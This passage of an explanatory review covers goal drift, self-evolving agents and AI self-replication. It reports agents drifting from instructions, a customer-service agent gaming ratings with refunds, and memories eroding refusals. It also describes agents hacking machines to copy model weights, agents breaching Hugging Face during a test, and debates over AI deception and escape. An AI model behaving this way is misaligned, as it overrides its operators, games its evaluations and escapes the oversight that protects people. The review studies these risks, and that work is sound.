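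In a harder test, the agent first had to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, then switch to its real goal of cutting emissions. It could drift by action, putting money into the wrong stocks or leaving it idle, or by omission, failing to sell the high-emission stocks left over from the first phase. Drift by omission was consistently larger. As the first phase got longer, Claude 3.5 Haiku still bought almost only the right stocks but kept more of the wrong ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted by action in 240 runs.

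Context length doesn't seem to be the main cause of drift. When the researchers replaced the first phase with a single repeated word fragment of the same length, most drift scores were much lower. When they instead replaced the agent's earlier replies with nonsense, drift increased with the number of replies, as if the models were continuing the pattern. Most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

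### Taking over from a drifting agent

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models. They measured drift at step $t$ as

$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5\,\frac{S_t - M_t}{B_t}$$

where $S_t$ is the money in stocks that suit the goal, $M_t$ the money in the others and $B_t$ the total. If the agent has invested everything, this is simply the share in the wrong stocks. The score returns to zero as soon as the agent corrects its portfolio.

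In the first test, agents had to maximise profit for 30 steps while messages pressed them to care about the environment. The older GPT-4o-mini drifted, but the newer models showed no drift beyond small fluctuations. The newer models were GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the last two tested both with and without extended reasoning.

The researchers then took one run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted and had the newer models continue it for ten steps. The instruction to maximise profit and the pressure both remained. Qwen3 and the standard version of Gemini continued the drifted behaviour and generally moved further from the goal. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude usually identified the right goal but did not fully act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the goal. Most models' results varied considerably between runs.

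In another takeover, GPT-4o-mini was supposed to cut emissions for 16 or 32 steps and then maximise profit, and a newer model replaced it ten steps after the switch. When the emissions phase lasted 16 steps, GPT-5.1 and the reasoning version of Gemini consistently reached zero drift within ten steps, but only GPT-5.1 did so when it lasted 32. The other models mostly put new money into profitable stocks but kept the stocks already held, which is drift by omission. In a similar run without a takeover, Qwen3 called two low-emission stocks prime candidates for sale, then kept them because it had "no explicit sell orders".

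Some of this may come from uncertainty about the instruction. Menon and colleagues had already added a line to Arike's prompt saying that money from earlier investments should also go into the best stocks. Without that line, GPT-5-mini recovered only partly from the first kind of takeover, but the line made little difference for most other models.

How reliably a model followed its system prompt did not predict how well it resisted drift. When a user message directly contradicted the prompt, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the prompt in every run, but Qwen3 came next, although it inherited drift easily. In another test, the researchers changed the goal in the system prompt from profit to emissions after 15 steps. Qwen3 and the standard version of Claude kept maximising profit. Qwen3 followed the record of past actions over the current instruction both here and in the takeover, which led it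 to keep an old goal in this test and abandon its current one in the takeover.

Inheritance was much weaker in a simulated emergency room, where agents had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones despite pressure from messages to put the sickest first. After a takeover under pressure, only Qwen3 still drifted noticeably. The difference may arise because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio, though the models' own values may also matter. A drift score measures only departure from the instruction, and many people would prefer an agent that drifted towards treating the sickest first.

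#### Inheritance through context

When a self-copying program inherits a damaged goal, the damage is in the code it runs. The models in the takeover tests had undamaged weights and received the text of the goal intact, but they inherited a record of another agent's behaviour. They could reject that record, as GPT-5.1 did. The people running an agent can also delete the record, though the agent then loses whatever was useful in it.

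In the Price equation, this kind of inheritance belongs to the copying term. The selection term is zero because the researchers chose which run to continue, and drifting agents did not gain more successors than faithful ones. Selection could occur if a company started new agents from the highest-rated transcripts.

Menon and colleagues tested a single handover, so their results don't show how drift would change along a chain of agents. It might level off or keep growing, like errors in successive generations of self-copying machines, depending on how much of it each agent passes on. Finding out would require testing several handovers in a row.

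### When the instruction conflicts with a model's values

An agent that resists goal drift in one setting may drift in another. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 programming tasks in a row, with a rule that favoured one value over another. One such rule told the agent to write passwords directly into the code for convenience. The code included arguments against the rule in comments supposedly written by colleagues or auditors.

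GPT-5 mini, which had kept to its goal at the investment fund, drifted here. Under a rule that favoured speed over security checks, it broke the rule in no runs at first but in every run by the ninth task. Pressure led to far fewer violations of rules that favoured security. Haiku 4.5 also drifted mostly towards security and privacy, but Grok Code Fast 1's clearest drift was away from privacy.

An owner may be glad that an agent refuses to put passwords in the code, but anyone who can edit the code could exploit the same tendency by inventing a security warning. According to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), testers still lack a standard criterion for drift. When an agent changes its priorities after new intelligence arrives, it is hard to tell whether it is adapting correctly or pursuing a mistaken reading of its orders.

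### Agents that change their memory, tools or weights

The agents described so far only accumulated context. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied agents that improve themselves by retraining their models, saving experiences, writing tools or rearranging the steps of their work. They use "misevolution" to mean self-improvement that goes in an unintended and harmful direction. They mostly measured safety, such as whether an agent refuses harmful requests, and did not test whether agents kept an assigned goal. Still, developers usually intend their agents to refuse such requests, even if the improvement process does not reward refusal.

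Changes to the weights had a gradual effect. In a method called Absolute-Zero, a model learns by setting itself coding problems and solving them. Shao and colleagues compared models before and after this training, and all of them had become less safe, although the problems contained nothing openly harmful. Extra safety training repaired only part of the damage.

Memory had a larger effect on a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B. After the agent saved lessons from three rounds of ordinary programming problems, it refused 54.4 per cent of requests to write malicious code, down from 99.4 per cent. The share of successful attacks rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent, although the model's weights had not changed. Telling the agent to treat the memories as reference material raised the refusal rate only to 66.9 per cent.

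A single incident can also change an agent's behaviour. In a customer-service simulation, an agent behaved safely for 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It learned to associate refunds with good ratings, and by round 60 its safety score had collapsed. The agent was gaming the criterion, since the company wanted satisfied customers but did not want to grant unreasonable refunds to get them.

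The researchers tested agent-written tools by giving agents a harmless task for which they might write a tool, then a second task in which a flaw in that tool could cause damage. Across eight models, agents handled the second task unsafely in an average of 65.5 per cent of cases. Each of the 25 cases targeted a known type of vulnerability, so this figure does not measure the share of all agent-written tools that are unsafe.

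*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that the content of the memories matters. Agents based on seven models all carried out more harmful requests after they were given memories that came only from harmless tasks. On one set of web tasks, the share of harmful requests carried out rose from 17 to 22 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 48 to 64 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2. With extra instructions of the same length instead of the memories, the shares were 17 and 49 per cent. The memories mostly showed how to complete tasks and rarely showed when to stop. After memories of refusals were added, the agents carried out fewer harmful requests but also refused more harmless ones.

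None of these experiments measures how often self-improving agents go wrong in ordinary use. Most tests used deliberately harmful requests. The tool test used ordinary-looking requests, but the researchers chose them to expose known weaknesses. Zhao and colleagues show that harmless experience can weaken an agent's refusals, but researchers would have to follow many agents through normal work to estimate how often agents drift without an attacker or a harmful request.

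### Selection among workflows

None of these results involved competition between variants of an agent. Either training adjusted one model, or one agent added to its own memories and tools. Some of the systems select which experiences to save or retrieve, but no agent leaves more copies of itself than another.

Shao and colleagues' test of workflows does involve selection among variants. They used AFlow, a system that starts with a workflow in which a model answers the question directly. AFlow tries changes, scores the resulting workflows on programming problems and builds on the promising ones, much as the Darwin Gödel Machine builds on coding agents that score well. After 20 rounds, the best workflow had the model write three independent answers and choose among them.

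This workflow looked harmless, but refusals of requests for malicious code fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent, and successful attacks rose from 54.4 to 83.1 per cent. The final step tended to select the most detailed answer. In one case, it selected a program that really communicated with an attacker's server over one that only printed messages. The score measured only programming, so being less safe did not lower a workflow's score. The engineer who bred programs to free disk space made the same kind of omission when she left people's work out of her script.

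*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey that draws on 683 papers, describes this danger in general terms. A self-evolving agent generates possible updates and uses a rule to select which ones to keep. If the rule is based only on local success, the agent can keep updates that are unsafe elsewhere. The survey presents this as "a possible mechanism of endogenous drift" and does not claim that usefulness and safety must conflict.

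The AFlow result fits this description, but it comes from a single search with one model. Testing whether selection caused the decline would require comparing the winning workflow with rejected workflows of similar length. If those were just as unsafe, the extra steps would be the cause, whether or not they improved the score.

### The Moltbook trilemma

In *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) make the much broader claim that no society of agents can evolve continuously, remain completely isolated from human correction and keep its safety unchanged all at the same time. Moltbook is a social network for AI agents.

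In the paper's model, $\pi^*$ is the ideal distribution of outputs by human safety standards, with nearly all its probability on a set of safe outputs. In each round, the agents produce $N$ outputs and retrain on them alone. Isolation means that the next round depends on the agents' current weights, $\Theta_t$, with no fresh information about $\pi^*$. It follows that

$$I(\pi^*;\Theta_{t+1}) \le I(\pi^*;\Theta_t)$$

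where $I$ measures how much information the weights contain about the human standard. An isolated group therefore can't gain such information, but the two sides may be equal, so this step alone does not show that it must lose any.

The argument for a loss relies on sampling. If a kind of output has probability $q$, all $N$ samples miss it with probability $(1-q)^N$, which is about 37 per cent when $q = 1/N$. Wang and colleagues assume that when the samples contain neither this kind of output nor anything similar, retraining tends to make it rarer. Under this assumption, they prove that once the probability of an important part of safe behaviour has fallen to about $1/N$, the group will tend to move further from $\pi^*$. They do not prove that every isolated group reaches that stage.

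Moving away from $\pi^*$ does not necessarily make a group dangerous. This measure would rate a group as less safe even if it gave only safe answers, but fewer and fewer kinds of them. Chance can also remove rare harmful outputs as easily as rare safe ones.

The model also assumes that every agent retrains in every round. A group could instead keep a copy of its original weights and return to it whenever its behaviour had changed too much, without needing new information from people. Wang and colleagues propose a similar reset as one remedy.

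The paper's evidence from Moltbook is a selection of striking posts, including some in which agents join an invented religion called Crustafarianism. These examples can't show how common such behaviour is, and the paper does not trace it to changes in the agents' weights. The paper also calls Moltbook both open-ended and closed, so it is unclear whether the network meets the condition of isolation.

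Wang and colleagues also ran two self-improving systems based on a small model, Qwen3-8B, for 20 rounds. In the system that retrained its weights, the average harmfulness of responses to attacks rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 5, and accuracy on a test of truthfulness fell. In the system that relied on memory, resistance to attacks declined more slowly but truthfulness fell more steeply. Both results are consistent with the theory, but the researchers did not run matching systems that received human correction, so they can't tell whether isolation caused the decline.

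## Whether current AI systems can reproduce and vary on their own

The agents in these experiments changed their memories, tools or weights, but none copied itself. To evolve as Tierra's programs did, with no person choosing among them, AI agents would have to copy themselves, and the copies would have to inherit differences that affected how many more copies were made. Researchers have mostly tested whether agents can copy themselves.

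### Copying on instruction

To reproduce completely, a language-model agent has to install both its weights and the code around them on another machine and start them there.

*RepliBench*, a 2025 benchmark from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests the skills needed for self-replication separately. Its 20 families of tasks cover obtaining a model's weights, paying for computing power, installing copies and keeping them running. In 15 of the families, the best of the seven models tested was more likely than not to succeed at least once in ten attempts. On the hardest variants, this was true in nine families. A model that succeeds in only 7 per cent of attempts would meet this standard. None of the models passed the kind of identity check that financial companies require, and they struggled to set up copies that would last.

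Some low scores may understate ability, because some models noticed that they were in a simulation and refused to continue. But a model that passed every part might still be unable to combine them.

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested whether AI systems can replicate themselves from start to finish. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024) counts a replication as successful if a running AI system, without human help, creates a separate, working system with the same functionality. Pan, Dai and colleagues reported in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) that 11 of 32 systems could replicate, including some small enough to run on a personal computer.

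But the Fudan researchers gave their systems the task, and the agent already had access to the place where the copy would go. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), working with Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI capabilities, did not give their agents this access. The agents had to break into another machine before copying anything to it.

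| Model doing the work | Weights it copied | Runs that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | its own | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | its own | 16 of 48 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B's | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B's | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B's | 0 of 47 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B's | 12 of 36 (33%) |

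The table leaves out runs in which the model refused. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of its 124 runs, and when these are included, it produced a copy in only 7 per cent of runs.

The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen's weights instead. Opus 4.6 did this successfully in 81 per cent of runs. This isn't self-replication by the Fudan definition, because the new system lacks the abilities of the one that made it, and any further copies would depend on what Qwen can do.

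In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India. Each copy set up the next, and the chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes. In repeated tests, copies of Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9 per cent of runs at the second step and 6 per cent at the third. A population grows only if each copy makes more than one further copy, on average, before it stops working or someone removes it. At a 6 per cent success rate, a copy would have to try about 17 machines, on average, to make one more.

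### Small models on cheap devices

The most capable models need expensive hardware. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a post that Anthropic published on 12 October, Zhou and Freeman (2026) asked whether small models could spread among household devices such as television boxes. A model with 9 billion weights got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models with up to 30 billion weights could complete many of the individual steps, but made mistakes when combining them.

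Only GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole sequence, and only in simplified tests. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, GLM-5.2 reached all eight simulated devices in four of five trials and seven in the other. The researchers had deliberately left the devices open. GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion weights, ran on a separate server and installed a different model with 8 billion weights on each device, so it did not reproduce itself.

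Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate, and think that small replicators may be possible soon after. The Straits Times, in *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, reported that small models would be able to replicate autonomously by the end of the year, but did not limit the claim to simplified tests. A small model that matched GLM-5.2 would pass the simplified tests, so the forecast could come true even if small models still could not spread to properly protected devices.

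Such replicators would also be slow. In another test, 15 television boxes together ran a model with 26 billion weights at 0.39 tokens (word fragments) per second. At that speed, a page of text would take nearly half an hour. Volný's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, a Czech news report on the post, says setting up a small model took 28 to 51 hours. It also gives Anthropic's estimate that a network of hijacked devices about as large as the largest recent ones could hold about 133,000 copies but would have no more total computing power than about 40 data-centre processors.

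### Reasons for doubt

Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* points out that Palisade's models reproduced because the researchers told them to, not because they decided to. The researchers also directed them to machines with deliberate weaknesses. Air and colleagues acknowledge that each target had a single, easily exploited flaw and none of the defences that real servers would have. Agents have had help in other tests too. A prototype that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes in his newsletter succeeded in about 37 per cent of full attempts, but it had ready-made tools for the copying step.

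File size is another obstacle. Qwen3.5-122B takes up about 119 gigabytes and needs a machine with powerful graphics processors, which few servers on the internet have. Air and colleagues think that finding suitable machines is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory. A smaller model would fit on more machines, but so far the models that fit on cheap devices cannot complete the sequence.

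A large transfer followed by heavy processor use is also easy to observe, though companies that run AI models do both routinely. Each replication took only 30 to 60 minutes, while companies typically take ten days to detect an intruder. Agents that rented servers instead would have to pay and, in some cases, prove their identity. Albeu's *Mungesa e qasjes së qëndrueshme në serverë pengon agjentët e IA-së*, an Albanian news article, relays a TechCrunch report in which Matthew Gray of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute suggests that unauthorised copying may be more likely inside an AI company. Machines that can run a large model are already available there, so neither file size nor payment would be much of an obstacle.

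It is less clear whether models would copy themselves without being told to. According to Air and colleagues, UK AISI saw no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, although models' measured ability to replicate rose from 5 to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025. They also cite *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), in which over half of the models tried to replicate when they had access to a cluster of machines and were under pressure to keep a service running.

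### What exact copies leave out

Even a model that spread widely would not necessarily evolve. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) points out that copies of a weight file are exact, so selection has no differences to act on. If several different models were spreading, selection could favour the one that spread fastest, but once it had displaced the others, no variation would remain.

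Random changes to the weights are a poor source of new variation. *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) argues that heritable variation is not naturally present in modern AI systems, because mutating a single large model makes it worse. But an agent could acquire differences in other ways:

- **Weights:** A model can train on new data or edit its weights deliberately. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a model with 27 billion weights that raised its accuracy on mathematics problems from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent with its best edit. Every session started again from the original weights, so improvements did not accumulate. Three smaller models made no edit or broke themselves.
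- **Prompts:** An agent can rewrite the instructions that it gives its successor. Most rewordings still make sense, so they are less likely to ruin the copy than random changes to the weights.
- **Memory:** An agent can pass on notes. Volný reports that when Anthropic's researchers had a small model pass notes from one generation to the next, the share of successful installations rose from 45 per cent to between 61 and 84 per cent.
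- **Surrounding code:** The copies in Palisade's tests already differed in their start-up scripts and settings. The researchers did not test whether later copies inherited these differences or reproduced better because of them.

*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) counts an agent as self-evolving only if its changes outlast the current session. For a lineage to evolve, its copies must also inherit those changes. In a minority of Palisade's successful runs, the agent downloaded fresh weights from Hugging Face, a public library of AI models, instead of copying the weights on its own machine. A lineage that always reproduced this way would lose any changes to its weights each time, though it could still pass on notes and prompts.

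Text is much easier to copy than weights. *Personality Self-Replicators* considers agents that would spread by copying the text that defines their "personality", but not the model that runs it. These agents would vary easily, but each copy would need access to a model, and the model's supplier could cut off that access.

### Language models that do evolve

Hintze produced evolution in language models small enough to retrain every generation. When prompted with "Let there be life!", a model writes out a program, which serves as its genome. A surrounding system called the box runs this program to build a new model and trains it to reproduce the same text. The box therefore uses the genome both as instructions to run and as text to copy, like the tape in von Neumann's design. Mutations are mistakes the model makes when writing out the text. The first ancestor made 14 exact copies in 20 attempts,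 and every mutation was fatal. But when Hintze added comments to the program, which the computer ignores, a misspelt word survived and all 20 of the mutant's offspring inherited it.

He then started a population of 100 from a deliberately poor copier. Each model had a computing budget $B$ per generation, spent $C$ on its own training, and paid $R$ for each offspring, so it produced

$$k = \left\lfloor \frac{B-C}{R} \right\rfloor$$

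With $B = 40$, $C = 15.6$ and $R = 1$, the ancestor had 24 offspring, of which only one or two were exact copies. The box drew the next generation at random from everyone's offspring, without scoring them. After 16 generations, the share of exact copies had risen from 5.5 to 92 per cent because two mutations had improved how the models trained.

In an earlier version, the box selected parents by how few resources they used in training. A mutant that scored well because it hardly trained at all filled 99 of the 100 parent places in one generation. Its offspring could not reproduce, and the population died out.

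Other experiments followed single lineages, with a script selecting the parent at each step. One lineage carried 100 facts that had no effect on selection. After 300 steps, 26 of the lines containing them had mutated, and the model correctly answered 84 of 100 questions about the facts. Another lineage carried a controller for a simple game in which an agent catches small falling blocks and avoids large ones. The script selected for success at this game, and the controller became perfect in 107 steps. Code outside the controller deteriorated and the resources needed to make a copy doubled, because the script did not select for lower resource use.

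#### The cost of evolving larger models

Training takes far less compute for these models than for large ones. Hintze tried a version in which the model passes on its weights directly and the program it writes adds random changes to them. He ran 400 populations at four mutation rates. Their controllers' average accuracy rose only from 50 per cent to between 57 and 60 per cent, and most populations at the highest rate died out. Twelve survived by disabling the line of code that caused mutations, which protected their offspring from harmful changes but left the lineage unable to adapt.

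Hintze also used the output of a real language model, Qwen3-0.6B, to train a new model. The new model learned to copy the genome almost perfectly, but on standard tests it beat guessing by only about a third as much as its parent did. Making one copy of this quality took about two days on a data-centre processor. Hintze estimates that making a population of 100 better copies would take about four and a half years on one consumer graphics card. In his tests, the smallest model that could write a working genome had 27 billion weights, 45 times as many as Qwen3-0.6B.

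Varying the prompts avoids these costs. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) uses 20 agents that run on the same model and differ only in their system prompts. The agents earn money by answering arithmetic questions, and the same model rewrites prompts to introduce variation. A language model may tend to reword instructions in a particular direction, so a neutral version removes agents at random to show how rewriting changes the prompts without selection. The market replaces removed agents, so the agents don't have to copy themselves.

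None of these experiments shows sustained evolution among capable agents that copy themselves. Palisade stopped its chain after three steps, and Hintze notes that work on AI self-replication has so far consisted of copying weights. To show such evolution, researchers would have to follow many generations and find that inherited differences, such as those in notes or prompts, changed how many copies the agents left.

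### The Hugging Face incident

Agents can also do unexpected things together without evolving. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored, not to steal the answers.

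The agents together pursued the test's objective in a way its designers had not intended, but this did not require descent or selection among variants. The agents could learn a method from one another's messages during the test, whereas a useful mutation in Tierra spreads only as its carriers leave more copies. Messages could become replicators if agents kept reposting them and some versions spread faster than others, but the number of messages does not show whether this happened.

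According to Albeu, switching the models off has so far been enough for engineers to contain the incidents that followed. It may not be enough once copies run on machines the engineers don't control.

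## The dispute over who controls the reproduction of AI

Nearly every copy of an AI model exists because a person or company decided to make it. Developers choose which versions to release and build on, and customers choose which to use. Since 2023, philosophers, biologists and AI researchers have argued over whether these choices protect people from the kind of evolution that produced Tierra's parasites, or are already an early form of it.

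### Competition among developers

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, because natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and tends to produce selfish behaviour. Hendrycks, who works at the Center for AI Safety, uses "selfish" for behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not this is intended. By this definition, even an AI system that takes over somebody's job is often behaving selfishly.

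Hendrycks supports the first premise with Lewontin's conditions. Companies, armies and individuals will want different agents, which provides variation. New agents will resemble old ones because developers customise existing systems, or reuse the same data and designs when they start from scratch. And people will copy some agents more than others. Hendrycks compares this to web browsers. Chrome spread because it had features users wanted, and Microsoft eventually replaced Internet Explorer with a browser based on the same technology.

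For the second premise, he imagines companies that give their agents goals with limits, such as "don't break the law". A less scrupulous company writes "don't get caught breaking the law". Its agent can do everything the other agents can, and sometimes something more profitable, so competitors copy it even if nobody wants a dishonest agent. Meanwhile, every month without a mistake gives companies a reason to drop another human check, and those that keep their checks fall behind.

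The browsers support the first premise much better than the second. They met Lewontin's conditions for decades, and became faster and more secure because people preferred them that way. The story about looser limits gives a specific reason for selection to favour harmful behaviour, but it depends on who pays for the harm. A company that expects to lose more from fines and lawsuits than it gains from looser limits will choose the stricter agent. Hendrycks calls the story speculative, and accepts that companies and countries could prevent this kind of competition if they coordinated on an unprecedented scale.

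### Domestication

In their 2025 philosophy paper *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. They rely on Godfrey-Smith's idea of a Darwinian space. Lewontin's conditions only separate natural selection from everything else. Godfrey-Smith instead places each population in an imaginary space whose dimensions measure such things as how faithfully offspring resemble their parents and how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. Bacteria in a dish score highly on all of these and are a textbook case. Populations that score lower still evolve, but Darwin's theory explains less about them.

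Boudry and Friederich argue that evolution becomes less typically Darwinian as intelligent agents direct it more from above. They call such directed evolution domestication. AI developers select variants for the traits they want, which may include obedience and a lack of aggression, so even a ruthless market need not reward selfishness. But this conclusion depends on human supervision. According to the abstract reprinted in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), superintelligent AI systems that "went feral", reproducing and competing without that supervision, could gravely endanger human societies.

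A population's position in Darwinian space matters less in this dispute than what the breeder wants. Fox breeders and predators both act through the selection term of the Price equation, but they leave different foxes alive to breed. A developer can also direct evolution with great foresight towards something that harms everyone else.

It also matters who directs the evolution of AI. Developers use their foresight to steer a lineage towards their own aims. If AI agents design their successors and spread without supervision, their foresight may only help them find out sooner what gets them copied.

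Animal breeding also offers limited reassurance. Darwin distinguished "methodical" selection, for traits that breeders want, from "unconscious" selection, which changes other traits because animals live and breed in captivity. *Maladaptation in feral and domesticated animals* describes both. It adds that feral dogs, cats and pigs are thriving around the world, although biologists often assume that domestication leaves animals badly adapted to life outside captivity. Another review, *Getting Back to Nature*, concludes that domestication is not always one-way.

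A commenter on one of Boudry's essays points out that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than to bite them. An escaped AI system would similarly start with the traits its developers had given it. How long its descendants kept those traits would depend on whether the traits helped or hindered copying.

### Breeders and ecosystems

In *Evolvable AI*, published in PNAS in April 2026, the evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels distinguish two ways AI might evolve. In a breeder scenario, people set the selection criterion and control which variants are copied. In an ecosystem scenario, variants spread according to how well they persist and copy themselves, without anyone choosing among them.

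The distinction is much the same as the one between domesticated and feral organisms. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* gives examples of the domesticated kind, such as Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt, which evolve better instructions for language models. Tierra, which is confined to a simulated computer, is an example of the feral kind.

Müller and colleagues think the breeder scenario is less likely to end in catastrophe, but they don't consider it safe. Breeding cows for more milk doesn't make them better at escaping, but AI developers select for cognitive ability, which might help a system deceive people or escape. Thousands of years of breeding made animals easier to control, but the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* warns that selection for intelligence could have the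 opposite effect.

The argument is about a side effect of selection, which has a simple formula. Suppose breeders select only for trait $x$, and $y$ is another trait that they ignore. If copies inherit both traits, and $y$ changes with $x$ along a straight line, selection that raises the average of $x$ by $\Delta\bar x$ also changes the average of $y$ by

$$\Delta \bar y = \frac{\text{Cov}(x,y)}{\text{Var}(x)}\,\Delta \bar x$$

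Milk yield and skill at escaping have a covariance of about zero. Suppose instead that cognitive ability and skill at escaping have a correlation of 0.5. Each standard deviation of improvement in ability would then bring an unintended improvement of half a standard deviation in skill at escaping.

The replication tests are consistent with this. Claude Opus 4.6 was far better than Claude Opus 4 at breaking into a machine and starting a model there. That skill probably came from general improvements in programming and computer use, though developers may also have trained some of it directly.

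In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, an essay on the PNAS paper, Boudry objects that chess programs have been getting stronger for decades without becoming harder to control. But being good at chess doesn't help a program break into a computer. His more important point is that being able to escape is different from being inclined to. The models in the replication tests broke into machines because the researchers told them to.

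Developers can also select for obedience directly, as the fox breeders selected for tameness. The formula covers only traits that breeders ignore. If developers can measure obedience well and are willing to give up some ability for it, they can counteract the side effect.

### The exchange of July 2026

Boudry condensed his essay into a commentary, which PNAS published in July 2026 alongside a short response, *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026). He then responded on his own site. Everyone involved agreed that unsupervised evolution of AI would be dangerous, but they disagreed about how close it is and whether present arrangements hold it back.

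#### Many breeders

In their original paper, Müller and colleagues had objected that domestication presumes central control. Anyone can download an open-weight model (one whose weights are published), modify it and pass it on. With so many people selecting, they wrote, the process "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". A company may select for docility, but platforms that later use its models may favour whatever holds users' attention or gets past filters, and attackers may favour skill at hacking.

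Boudry replies that having many breeders is quite different from having none. Thousands of farmers and dog owners with no common plan produced medieval crops and dog breeds. They bred for different traits because their tastes differed, and similar differences among the people who breed AI make it less likely that all AI systems will converge on one selfish type. If attackers breed a dangerous system, the harm comes from human intentions, as it does when tobacco companies make cigarettes more addictive.

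He is right that many human choices do not amount to an ecosystem scenario. But his reply is weaker evidence that people will get what they want. Ofria controlled exactly which organisms the system deleted, and still bred ones that played dead. Different breeders can also reward the same trait without meaning to. Dog breeds vary widely in size and shape, yet nearly all of them tolerate people, because nearly every breeder wanted that. If every platform prefers models that keep users talking, models everywhere may become more flattering, even if they differ in other ways.

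When people choose which AI systems are copied, at least someone can change the criterion. A regulator can fine a platform, but a program that copies itself across unattended machines has no customer or owner whose preferences the regulator could change.

#### Testing behaviour

Müller and colleagues argue that even careful breeding can go wrong because developers can only test what complex systems do, without understanding how they work inside. Such tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry answers in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders worked this way for millennia, choosing dogs by their behaviour with no knowledge of genetics.

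The comparison with dogs leaves out how often a single model acts. Suppose a model fails disastrously in one task out of 100,000. It has about a 90 per cent chance of passing all of 10,000 tests. If its copies then carry out ten million tasks a day, they will fail about 100 times a day. A dog with an equally rare fault might never show it in its lifetime.

#### Deception

Müller and colleagues also wrote that language models already show deceptive abilities, making it harder to tell which systems are safe. Boudry thinks the models only appear to deceive. The false eyes on a moth's wings spread because they help the moth's genes get copied, but a model gains nothing by misleading a user. Models learn from text by people, who often deceive one another, so they produce deceptive text where it seems to fit the story. And when companies catch a model deceiving, they retrain it, which makes deception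 a disadvantage.

The reply is that deception gives a system leverage over people whether it evolved or came from training. This seems right about the harm, because someone who acts on a false report is misled even if the model that wrote it had nothing to gain.

Boudry's claim that a model's spread never depends on deceiving anyone also applies better to a single conversation than to successive versions of a model. Companies build on versions that do well in tests, and Hendrycks lists merely appearing useful among the traits that could help an AI system spread. Retraining removes the deception that people notice, so any variants that deceive only where nobody looks have an advantage. Neither side estimates how often training produces such variants.

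#### Targets and drives

Boudry's more fundamental objection is to the word "goal". He argues that animals have drives that persist in every situation and are tied to self-preservation, while AI systems have narrow, programmed targets. A language model that nobody prompts will "just sit there impassively". He accepts that evolution in the wild could give machines real drives, but only after an enormous number of generations.

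"Programmed" is not quite the right word for a trained network. The agents in CoinRun were rewarded only for reaching the coin, yet many ran past it. A system can also do harm while pursuing a goal it was assigned. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while working on a test, and the attack can be explained without assuming they had an urge to survive. Tierra's programs filled the memory and exploited one another without representing any goal.

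The lack of drives is therefore a reason to doubt that a model would try to escape for its own sake. It offers little protection if an agent copies itself as a step in a task, or if a person releases it. Boudry himself thinks somebody will probably release a self-replicating AI system at some point, by accident or on purpose.

#### Computer viruses

He doesn't expect such a release to end the world. Computer viruses are the nearest thing to feral AI, and attackers and defenders have been competing for decades without a true catastrophe. Parasites also rarely kill off all their hosts. Obedient AI systems could help hunt down the feral ones, so only a system that improved itself faster than anyone could respond would win permanently.

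The record of computer viruses is encouraging, but it mostly shows people competing with other people. Some viruses alter their own code to avoid recognition, in ways their programmers built in. A virus that could read a description of the defence and write a new method of attack would be a different kind of threat. Defenders would have similar tools, so it is unclear who would gain more.

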